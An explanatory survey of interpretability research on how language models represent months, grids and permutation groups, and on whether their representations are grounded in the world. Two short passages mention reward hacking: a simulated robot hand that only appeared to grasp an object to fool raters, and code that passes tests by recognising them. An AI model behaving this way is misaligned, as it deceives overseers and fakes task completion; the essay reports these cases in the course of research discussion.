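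To locate the addition, the team trained a method to find small sets of directions whose values they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could change the answer directly. The circle of months didn't appear at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25.

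The team then transferred the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Across all the month problems, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the transfer. A model that had already rotated around a twelve-month circle would have lost that difference. Transfers in the other direction also worked, with the result of 6 + 8 producing February in a month problem.

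The model's natural mistakes also suggest that it adds first and then converts the sum, rather than rotating. When the number added was within one cycle, most errors came on problems whose answer passed the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". Rotation would make these problems no harder than others, but adding first requires an extra step to convert 14 to 2. The model answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but transferring its result into an addition problem often revealed the correct sum of 30.

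Circles are still involved in the addition, but they are circles for numbers. The team found them with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, as this example for 6 + 8 shows:

| Numbers in one full turn | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | What the sum could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Any even number |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, ... |
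| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, ... |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, ... |
| 12 (not used for the addition) | 180° | 240° | 60° | 2, 14, 26, ... |

The circles with larger periods narrow down the number, and those with smaller periods sharpen the distinction between neighbouring answers. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other feedforward neurons in that layer instead, it fell only to 86%.

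The month circle is therefore part of how the model processes the question and produces the answer, but the model doesn't add by moving around the circle. The circle helps identify the starting month at the word "August", then reappears after the addition, as the model converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model makes this conversion, so the circle's order could still matter there. The results also don't show how Mistral 7B does the task, or how Llama answers questions about earlier months or the distance between two months.

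### Grids that appear during a prompt

A language model learns the structure of the calendar and of line widths in training, but it can also pick up the structure of something that first appears in a prompt. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words at the points of a hidden grid and gave a model the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. As the walk grew longer, the model's activations for the words came to resemble the grid.

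Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models could use such a grid. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2. The hidden structures were grids of 16 or 25 words and lines of the same sizes. The team measured the match partly by adding up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words and dividing by the total for all pairs:

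E = Σ(neighbours) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. A lower E means neighbours on the grid have activations that are closer together. The team generally chose the walk length at which distances between activations best matched distances on the grid, then gave the models two tasks.

In one task, a model had to name a word that could come next in the walk. In the other, it received pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word.

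| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the walk directly | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 | Reliably a valid next word |
| Give the next word in a reply to the user | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 | Much less reliable |
| Apply a one-step or two-step rule on the 16-word grid | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 | About 40% correct |
| Apply the same rules with every word's coordinates listed | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 | Over 75% correct for some models |
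| Apply a rule on a grid after a walk of 1,500 words | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Far worse than on lines |

The activations matched the grid about equally well whether the model continued the walk or replied to the user, so a worse match can't explain the difference. Even continuing the walk doesn't require a grid, because a model could repeat a word that had followed the current one earlier.

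The scores of about 40% are also only a little above what guessing would achieve. For the one-step rule, a model that picked a neighbour at random from the walk would be right about 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the six examples use twelve of the sixteen words and the question uses another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time, without knowing anything about the grid.

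Listing the coordinates helped, and the two Gemini models then applied the rule almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty wasn't in learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations resembled the grid less in the examples of the rule than during the walk. They conclude that the grid was largely "inert", meaning present but playing little part in the later task. The reasoning models they tested all date from 2025, and newer ones have since been released.

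### What a few demonstrations change

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got models to use the grid more by putting up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own random walk, examples of the rule "move two steps right", and a correct answer. The fruit names on the grid changed each time, so a model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier demonstration.

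Their main experiments used three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and five kinds of grid, including one whose edges wrap round. Demonstrations improved accuracy for every combination of model and grid, and the gains levelled off as more were added. Demonstrations based on differently shaped grids also helped.

A probe could tell which words were neighbours on the grid about equally well with or without demonstrations. But the grid had moved to different directions in activation space, so a probe trained on activations produced with demonstrations failed on those produced without them. More of the model's attention also went to the random walk instead of the examples of the rule.

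To test whether the model used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that a probe used to find it. This lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing the same number of random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. They describe the model's use of the grid as still partial and warn that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that can't be the answer.

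The unused grid may be a trace of the input. If each word's activation picks up a little of the words that come before it in the walk, neighbours on the grid will have more similar activations, because they often follow one another. A grid would then appear whether or not the model uses it. This would be a small-scale version of the co-occurrence explanation for months and cities.

Alternatively, the grid may already be a representation, even before the model has a task that uses it. Demonstrations leave its shape roughly intact and increase its effect on the answer, as one would expect if the model already had the information and lacked only a way to use it. But the change in directions means that demonstrations also change the activations, rather than only connecting the same ones to a new process.

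On Harding's account, whether the grid represents the words' positions depends on the task. It can represent them when a model uses it to answer, but not in a prompt where it has no effect. Shea's account leaves more room for an unused representation, because why a mechanism exists also matters. If training favoured such layouts because they helped models predict text, the grid could be a representation that sometimes fails to reach the process that would use it. If the layout is only a by-product of how attention mixes words, it is a trace. Neither study tested why training gives models this tendency, so for prompts without demonstrations, the evidence suggests only that the grid mirrors the words' positions and that models make little use of it.

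### When an intervention misleads

Much of the evidence that models use this geometry comes from changing their activations, but a successful change doesn't always show what the model normally does. Pushing an activation far outside its usual range may make later layers respond in ways they never do in ordinary use. When Feucht and colleagues used the number circles to steer Llama's answers, they set the radius to ten times its normal value. They take the need for such a large radius as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override later processing. Their case for base-10 addition is stronger because it also rests on the transfers between tasks and on switching off neurons.

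An intervention can also activate a connection that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two numbers, u and w. The first varies with the month, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the answer, but it never varies with the month. An analyst now transfers the value along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 from one month's activation to another's. If the two months differ by Δ in u, the change is

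((Δ, 0) · d) d = (Δ/2, Δ/2)

The transfer therefore changes w by Δ/2, which changes the answer. The model appears to have used the month stored in u, but only the analyst's choice of direction connected u to the answer. Methods that search for the directions with the strongest effect are especially prone to this error.

Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle to its average because other parts of the activation might also carry the day or month and interfere. With those parts disabled, the circle was enough to control the answer. But a model that normally relied on the other parts could give the same result, so the experiment is better evidence of what the circle can do than of how much the model depends on it.

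Interventions that have little effect can mislead too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a model's helix-shaped count of characters had little effect on lines of ordinary width, but the model's errors grew as the lines got wider. Testing only ordinary widths would have suggested that the helix did nothing. Matsutani and colleagues had to erase the grid repeatedly, retraining the probe each time, because one erasure could leave copies of the information elsewhere. Erasure can also remove too much. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same directions may carry unrelated features, though they consider this less likely for the character count, which is active almost all the time.

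Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the input instead of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. They predicted that the symbol would disturb the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the prompt about aluminum without changing the line's length, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code.

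## When different structures fit the same network

A successful intervention can fit more than one account of what a network computes. This is easiest to see in mathematics, where one domain can have several exact descriptions. In 2023 and 2024, two teams studied small networks of the same design, trained to multiply the members of a mathematical group, and reported different algorithms.

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, as in Storan and colleagues' work on chords. "Multiplying" two operations means doing one after the other.

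### Adding on a circle

Addition on a clock is a simple group. In addition modulo n, counting starts again at 0 after n − 1, so 5 + 4 is 2 when n is 7. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on an earlier study of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. That network turned each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number. This is the position reached after a steps around a circle, when each step covers k/n of a full turn. As in Llama's base-10 addition, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the network scored each possible answer c by

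cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

A cosine peaks when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and the next-highest answers, 1 and 3, each get 0.62. A second circle with k = 3 gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.90 each. Adding the scores from both circles gives the correct answer a total of 2 and every other answer at most 0.40. The network likewise combined several values of k.

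The circle for k = 3 puts the seven numbers in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. It mirrors addition as exactly as a circle in counting order does, but an analyst who looked only for counting order would miss it.

Finding the circles also doesn't show how the network combines two positions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe an alternative to exact rotation in which many neurons together approximate the answer. In that account, the score above is multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|. The peak stays in the right place but shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Measuring the peak's height for different pairs of numbers would therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms.

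### Reordering three objects

The disputed networks multiplied permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Three objects have six permutations, which form a group called S₃. The permutation 231 sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The product ab means "do b, then a". If a is 213 and b is 132, then ab is 231 but ba is 312, so order matters, unlike in addition.

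The permutations 123 and 132 leave the first object where it is. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, because doing one after the other still leaves the first object in place. The six permutations can also be sorted by where they send the first object:

- to place 1: 123 and 132
- to place 2: 213 and 231
- to place 3: 312 and 321

These sets are cosets of the subgroup. Sorting the permutations by which object ends up in place 1 gives another family of cosets.

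A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. "Representation" is again a purely mathematical term, and using it doesn't imply that a network's states stand for anything.

We can get a matrix representation of S₃ by putting the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Two permutations, 231 and 312, rotate the triangle by a third of a turn. Three others flip it over, and 123 leaves it in place. A different 2 × 2 matrix describes each of these movements.

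### Two algorithms for one task

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply permutations in three steps. The embeddings, the vectors that the network learns for its inputs, contain the matrices for a and b. The hidden layer multiplies these matrices to get the matrix for ab. The network then scores each candidate c by multiplying the matrix for ab by the matrix that undoes c and taking the trace of the result, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The correct c scores highest, with a trace of 2, because undoing it returns the triangle to its starting position. A wrong c leaves the triangle flipped, which gives a trace of 0, or rotated by a third of a turn, which gives −1.

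In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that neurons compare cosets instead. Suppose some neurons compute whether ab sends object 1 to place 3. To do this, they compare the place where b sends object 1 with the place from which a moves an object to place 3. If the two places are the same, ab sends object 1 to place 3.

A neuron can make this comparison with one subtraction. If the three places have the values −1, 0 and 1, the neuron subtracts the value of a's place from the value of b's, and the result is zero exactly when the places match. Because the neuron replaces negative results with zero, a second neuron has to subtract in the opposite order to detect the remaining mismatches. If either neuron fires, ab doesn't send object 1 to place 3, and the pair raises the scores of all the candidates that also don't send it there.

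With a = 213 and b = 132, b leaves object 1 in place 1, while a takes the contents of place 3 to place 3. The values −1 and 1 differ, so one of the neurons fires, correctly ruling out place 3. Nine such pairs cover every object and place. If every firing pair has the same effect, a candidate's score depends only on how many objects it sends to the same place as ab does:

| Candidate | Objects it sends to the same place as 231 | Trace |
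|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| 132 | 1 | 0 |
| 213 | 1 | 0 |
| 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always one less than the number of matches, so the network's output scores fit both columns perfectly and can't show which algorithm produced them.

### What each side found

Chughtai and colleagues examined a network trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, the group S₅. Two matrix representations accounted for nearly all the variation in its embeddings and about 85% of the variation in its output scores. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. They could also recover the matrices for the product ab of two permutations a and b almost exactly from the hidden layer. When they removed the directions that carried the 4 × 4 matrix for ab, the network did worse than random guessing,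 but removing the directions for a and b separately made no difference.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. In almost every neuron, the input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They removed the neurons that lacked this pattern, and 126 of the 128 S₅ networks lost no accuracy. They then altered the S₅ networks in ways for which their account makes definite predictions:

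| Change | Average accuracy | Explanation in terms of cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the embeddings for a and b | 1% | The two inputs use different families of cosets |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs to each neuron | 100% | Matching inputs still cancel |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | Matching inputs no longer cancel |
| Make negative results positive instead of zero | 100% | Each neuron can do the work of a pair |

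The last change also made the networks much more confident in the correct answers, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix algorithm doesn't predict.

They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices for even and odd. They also compared the weights that connect neurons to the output. These weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons for the same coset. The correlation was about zero between neurons for subgroups that differ only in which object stays fixed, although these neurons often belong to the same matrix representation. If the network computed with these matrices, it's unclear why the weights would differ so much.

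Stander and colleagues conclude that the first team had mostly observed side effects of the cosets. The three-object case shows how even the recovered matrices could be a side effect. The nine yes-or-no answers form a 3 × 3 grid, with a 1 wherever ab sends an object to a place and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two such grids combines their permutations, so the grids are a matrix representation. The 2 × 2 matrix is the same grid in different coordinates, with a constant part removed. An analyst could therefore recover the matrix for ab from a network that had only compared cosets. Recovering it shows that the network computed ab, but not that it multiplied two matrices to do so.

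### A combined account

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron belongs to a single matrix representation and also responds to cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron can have both properties only if its weights come from a set of vectors that the matrices permute.

For three objects, these vectors can point to the corners of the triangle. The values −1, 0 and 1 in the example are then the corners' positions along a line through the triangle. In the networks that fit the account, all the neurons for a given set of corners use the same line. The coset account did not specify these values or much of the output weights, and the matrix account did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

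The combined account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The matrices of the common representation can rearrange a set of five vectors, while those of the rare one need a set of at least ten. A full circuit requires a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the common representation needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

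Wu and colleagues checked how complete an explanation is by turning it into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised network and worked out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the correct answer above every other answer by more than this difference, the real network must also get it right. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy in less time than trying every input.

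Wu and colleagues used their own account to guarantee close to 100% accuracy for about half the networks, but the guarantee was 0% for most of the rest. Computing it took about a third as long as an exhaustive check. Many of the networks where the guarantee failed departed from the account, for example by using different lines for different neurons. The coset account alone gave a guarantee of 0% in every case. Wu and colleagues caution that this isn't strong evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a guarantee involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

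They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Predicting the solution before training

More recently, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which structures training must produce. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they analyzed a simplified network that squares each neuron's input and is trained on the whole multiplication table. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (paired with its complex conjugate if its matrices involve complex numbers). Its weights also take the form that Wu and colleagues had observed, in which two vectors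 determine a whole matrix of coefficients.

This supports the part of the matrix account that concerns single neurons. It doesn't by itself imply that the weights are constant on cosets, which requires some permutations to leave one of the two vectors unchanged. The networks in the dispute also used a different rule for their neurons and were trained on only part of the table.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) predicted before training where the embeddings would end up. They looked for sets of directions that respect the symmetry of the multiplication table and still distinguish every permutation. For S₅, only two sets of the smallest size qualify, each with 16 dimensions out of 120. Their networks normally memorised the training examples within 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to do well on new pairs. Confining the embeddings to one of the predicted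 sets reduced that median to 150 steps.

They could also predict how badly a network would do without the right directions. If its embeddings show only whether a permutation is even or odd, it can't distinguish the 60 permutations of each kind, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 in 60.

These results show that the networks depend on a particular set of directions, but they don't distinguish the matrix account from the coset account. Once the average is removed, the facts about which object goes where span the same space as the 16 numbers in a 4 × 4 matrix, so both accounts fit within that space.

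### Matching any algorithm to any network

The dispute over groups involved two carefully chosen algorithms. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. They prove that almost any algorithm will fit if the method is flexible enough.

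The researcher uses an alignment map to convert an activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. They then copy the values of those coordinates from one run of the network to another, convert the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose every input gives a different activation, and some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. An unrestricted map could then run the algorithm itself by identifying the input from the activation, working out what the algorithm would do, and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect match always exists under these conditions if the network also solves the task, has a limited enough range of possible inputs (all finite texts would qualify),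 and can fit the algorithm's steps in order.

In experiments, they found such matches even for networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete stories about two people, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm worked out the answer from the order of the names. With a flexible map, its predictions matched the effects of 100% of interventions on language models with random weights.

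The natural response is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Even a flexible map failed when they tested it on names that weren't in the map's training data, so it had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable.

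Both limits restore much of what we can learn from the test, but both can be disputed. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have done part of the task themselves. A network could also store a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and earlier researchers had not agreed on a limit for probes either.

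Limiting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The matrices and the facts about cosets can be converted into each other linearly, so a linear map can find either. In small networks trained on logical functions, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms that passed the causal test perfectly, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fitted equally well. It also found several circuits (subsets of the network's parts) that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

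Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input statistics while keeping the task fixed led to different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but these circuits performed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found circuits that were not interchangeable. An analyst can report either of two circuits without misdescribing the computation if they do the same thing, but otherwise the explanation depends on the choice of method.

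### Tests that separate rival structures

Removing neurons can separate rival accounts if the accounts predict different errors. Suppose that a network for three objects lost all the neurons that detect where objects 1 and 2 go. On the coset account, it could still determine where object 3 goes, so when the correct answer was 231, its only wrong answer should be 321. If the neurons instead held arbitrary mixtures of matrix entries, removing the same number of them might also lower overall accuracy, but there would be no reason to expect 321 in particular.

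New inputs can distinguish between two accounts only when the accounts make different predictions about them. Both accounts of group multiplication predict correct answers for pairs left out of training, so success on those pairs doesn't favor either account. But for Llama's calendar arithmetic, rotation and base-10 addition made different predictions about sums of 3 and 15.

Researchers can also test an account on a network where they know it is false, as Wu and colleagues did. If the account passes there too, its success elsewhere is weak evidence for it. A network with random weights can serve as this control, but a trained network that solves the task in another way is a harder one because it shares more of the behaviour the account is meant to explain.

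Tests of this kind can't rule out every rival. The movements of a triangle and the reorderings of three objects have exactly the same structure, so any change that made a network's internal states match one less closely would make them match the other less closely by the same amount. Williams's tests could therefore show that the network exploits this structure without showing whether its states are about triangles or objects. The training doesn't settle this either, because the network received only arbitrary labels for the six permutations.

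## Whether the mirrored domain is the world or the text about it

Unlike triangles and reorderings of three objects, the world and the text about it don't match perfectly. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, although Canberra is the capital. A network's map of places could follow either the text or the world where the two differ.

If a language model uses a map of cities to answer questions, the map might be about the cities or only about how people use the cities' names. Williams and colleagues treat this as an open question for interpretability.

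### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that text-trained models are confined to text comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). As Williams retells it, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the connection and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its replies seem sensible, but it cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

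They also expected the octopus to fail eventually, for instance when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the islanders may never notice the switch, so the argument no longer includes a prediction of failure. The only question left is whether signals that work perfectly well are about anything.

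Anders Søgaard replied in 2023 that similar structure can ground meaning without contact with the world. If the octopus arranges its signals by how the islanders use them, and the things on the islands have a matching arrangement, then each signal has a counterpart in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite another 2023 study as support, in which Søgaard and two colleagues fitted linear maps between the internal spaces of 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images. The later work by Koepke and colleagues suggests that agreement between language and vision models is mostly coarse.

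A structural match also doesn't settle whether a network represents the world or only the text about it. The text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so a map that a network extracts from text need not describe a real place. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure alone might be enough for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words. For "coconut", they think a representation also needs a causal link to coconuts and a suitable history of learning.

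The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Williams sees a difficulty for accounts that rely on this kind of connection, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

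### What training counts as success

Williams's own approach starts from Shea's account, on which a system's states are about whatever it has to get right to succeed. He argues that, for a trained network, success is whatever its training reinforced.

To illustrate this, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a short while the news hardly spreads and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw".

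When a model learns only to predict the next word, an algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model accordingly. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether the resulting sentence is true. By this standard, "Warsaw" is still the right answer after the move, because it is still the most likely next word.

The usual penalty in this kind of training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. Suppose 95% of new sentences name Warsaw and 5% name Kraków. A model that gives Warsaw 95% probability has an average penalty of about 0.20. A model that gives Kraków 95% probability is right about Poland, but its average penalty is about 2.85. Further training on this text would push it towards the false answer.

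Developers usually train chatbots further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the chatbot's reward. The people comparing answers may judge whether they are honest, helpful and harmless. Williams argues that this training can discourage false answers because they are false, which prediction training never does. The task of a model trained this way includes giving true answers. If Poland moved its capital, "Warsaw" would immediately become a wrong answer for this model but would still be right for a model trained only on prediction, because of their different training.

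We can't tell how a model performs a task just from knowing what the task is. Williams points out that a model trained only on prediction could use accurate information about capitals as an intermediate step. To continue an essay by someone who knows little geography, it might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. A fine-tuned model could also keep relying on word statistics wherever these usually give the right answer. Williams thinks fine-tuning gives us more reason to expect structures that match the world, but only experiments on a particular model can show whether it has them.

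Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next word, from further functions it performs by doing so. Training a model for truthfulness gives it the function of stating facts, so it misrepresents the world when it states a falsehood. They suggest that a prompt can also create such a function temporarily. If a user gives the model colour words paired with colour codes and asks for another code, the model's answer can be right or wrong about the colour.

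In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and tracks the board because this helps it predict. Board games are a favourable case because a complete list of moves can't go out of date the way text about Poland can.

### Raters who are wrong

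Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the question is how representations connect with things in the world, but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have answered it. One objection to their answer is that raters reward what they believe, which may not be true. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw". The verdict on the model's answer then depends on how we describe what training rewarded:

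| What training rewarded | Is "Warsaw" still right after the move? |
|---|---|
| The likeliest next word | Yes, while most text names Warsaw |
| The true answer | No |
| The answer that raters believe | Yes, until the raters hear the news |

Raters' beliefs have differed from the facts in practice. In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported using people's ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

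Ratings may not reflect what raters believe. *Position*, a paper on measuring human preferences, reviews evidence that people often answer questions without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot. According to the paper, this is especially common for value-laden judgements, so it probably affects ratings of fairness more than ratings of answers about capital cities.

One reply, based on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, is that a state can have a function it often fails to perform. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. Their alarm states are still about predators. Similarly, a model could have the function of stating facts even if fallible raters had trained it to get some of them wrong.

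This reply assumes that the rewards gave the model the function of stating facts, which is the point in dispute. In Shea's frog example, a pellet provides no nourishment, so it can't help to maintain the frog's habit of snapping at small black things. But a false answer that a rater believes earns the full reward, so in this respect the rater's approval, rather than the truth of the answer, corresponds to the fly.

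A better reply is that the raters' beliefs depend on the facts. Most raters think Warsaw is Poland's capital because it is, and a careful rater will look up anything doubtful. Children also learn capitals from teachers who reward the answers the teachers believe, and nobody concludes that the children are thinking about their teachers' opinions. An objector can answer that children have other sources of correction, such as a visit to Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they are connected to the world only through people.

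Some training doesn't use raters' opinions. Developers can run a program that a model has written and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. The model gets no reward for a program that crashes, however convincing the code looks. This is a good reason to think that some of the model's states could be about what programs do, but little reason to think that others are about Poland, unless a test depends on Polish geography. However, a program might pass without solving the problem, by recognising the tests and returning the expected outputs.

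Coelho Mollo and Millière find a closer connection with the physical world in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These models learn from images, language and records of movement together, and training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose successful actions. If a language model attached to a robot only translates requests into commands for a separate controller, its own states gain no new connection with the objects the robot moves.

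Any account based on training history also needs evidence about that history. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish whether a mechanism helps a system now from whether training kept the mechanism because it helped. In both an agent in a small simulated world and a set of pretrained word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism improved current performance, but they couldn't establish why training had kept it. Similarly, if removing a language model's map of cities made its answers worse, that would show that the map helps now, but not why training kept it. Researchers could get some evidence about why by training copies of the model with and without rewards for true answers and comparing what happened to the map.

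### A hidden cause or only its traces

In Karkada and colleagues' model of the seasons, a hidden variable, the time of year, produces the word statistics behind the month circle. Distance could do the same for cities, if writers mention neighbouring cities together because they are close. The real distances would then explain both the pattern in the text and the map in the network, which would be a reason to think the map is about distances.

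The opposing argument is that the network needs only the pattern in the text. Let W be the state of the world, T the training text and N the trained network. For a model trained only to predict text,

P(N | T, W) = P(N | T)

Once we know the text, learning more about the world doesn't help us predict which network training will produce. Two different worlds that gave rise to the same text would produce the same network, apart from chance differences in training.

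But a similar equation holds for vision. If T is all the light that reaches someone's eyes, then, given T, the position of a cup makes no further difference to what the person sees. It doesn't follow that people see only light. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point with an imaginary network trained on recordings of everything millions of people have perceived and done. That network would have much richer information than a language model, but it too would learn only from people's contact with the world.

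So the equation can't show that the map is only about text. The person reaching for the cup succeeds only if the cup is where it seems to be, so success depends on the cup as well as on the light. We again have to ask whether training made a language model's success depend on places or only on words.

### When world and text diverge

In the Warsaw example, both sides expect the model to say "Warsaw", because neither thinks the model could learn of the move without new information. They disagree only about whether the answer is a mistake, which an experiment on the model's answers can't settle.

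A better test would use accurate text whose simple patterns are misleading. Suppose two towns at opposite ends of a country share a football rivalry, so reports often mention them together, while timetables and road directions show that they are far apart. A network that infers the country's layout from the text should place the towns far apart, while one that relies on how often their names occur together should place them too close.

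Simple word models tend to follow frequency in such cases, which is why the curve of years has kinks at the world wars. Most of the models Avery and colleagues tested also lost the map when every statement about it was equally frequent.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small grid worlds with text characters and showed language models how some direction words applied to them. GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, could extend what it had learned to other direction words, even in rotated worlds, where the usual associations of "north" would not have been enough. This shows that GPT-3 could fit known relations to a new layout after seeing examples, but it doesn't show what the model's activations for real places are about.

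Williams's test of success relevance is more direct. For capitals, a researcher would adjust a model's activations to better match either the real relations between countries and their capitals or the associations between their names in text. Australia and Nigeria would be useful cases because their names may occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. If the model relies on the real relations, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second. Better performance means giving more probability to the words people actually write if the model was trained only on prediction, or giving more true answers if it was fine-tuned on correctness.

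The result would depend on which text statistics the researcher chose. "Australia" may appear most often with "Sydney", but "Canberra" probably follows "the capital of Australia is" more often than "Sydney" does. If the rival structure included every pattern in the text, it would contain most facts that people have written down and would hardly differ from the real relations. The test can therefore rule out reliance on a particular set of simpler statistics, but not on text statistics in general.

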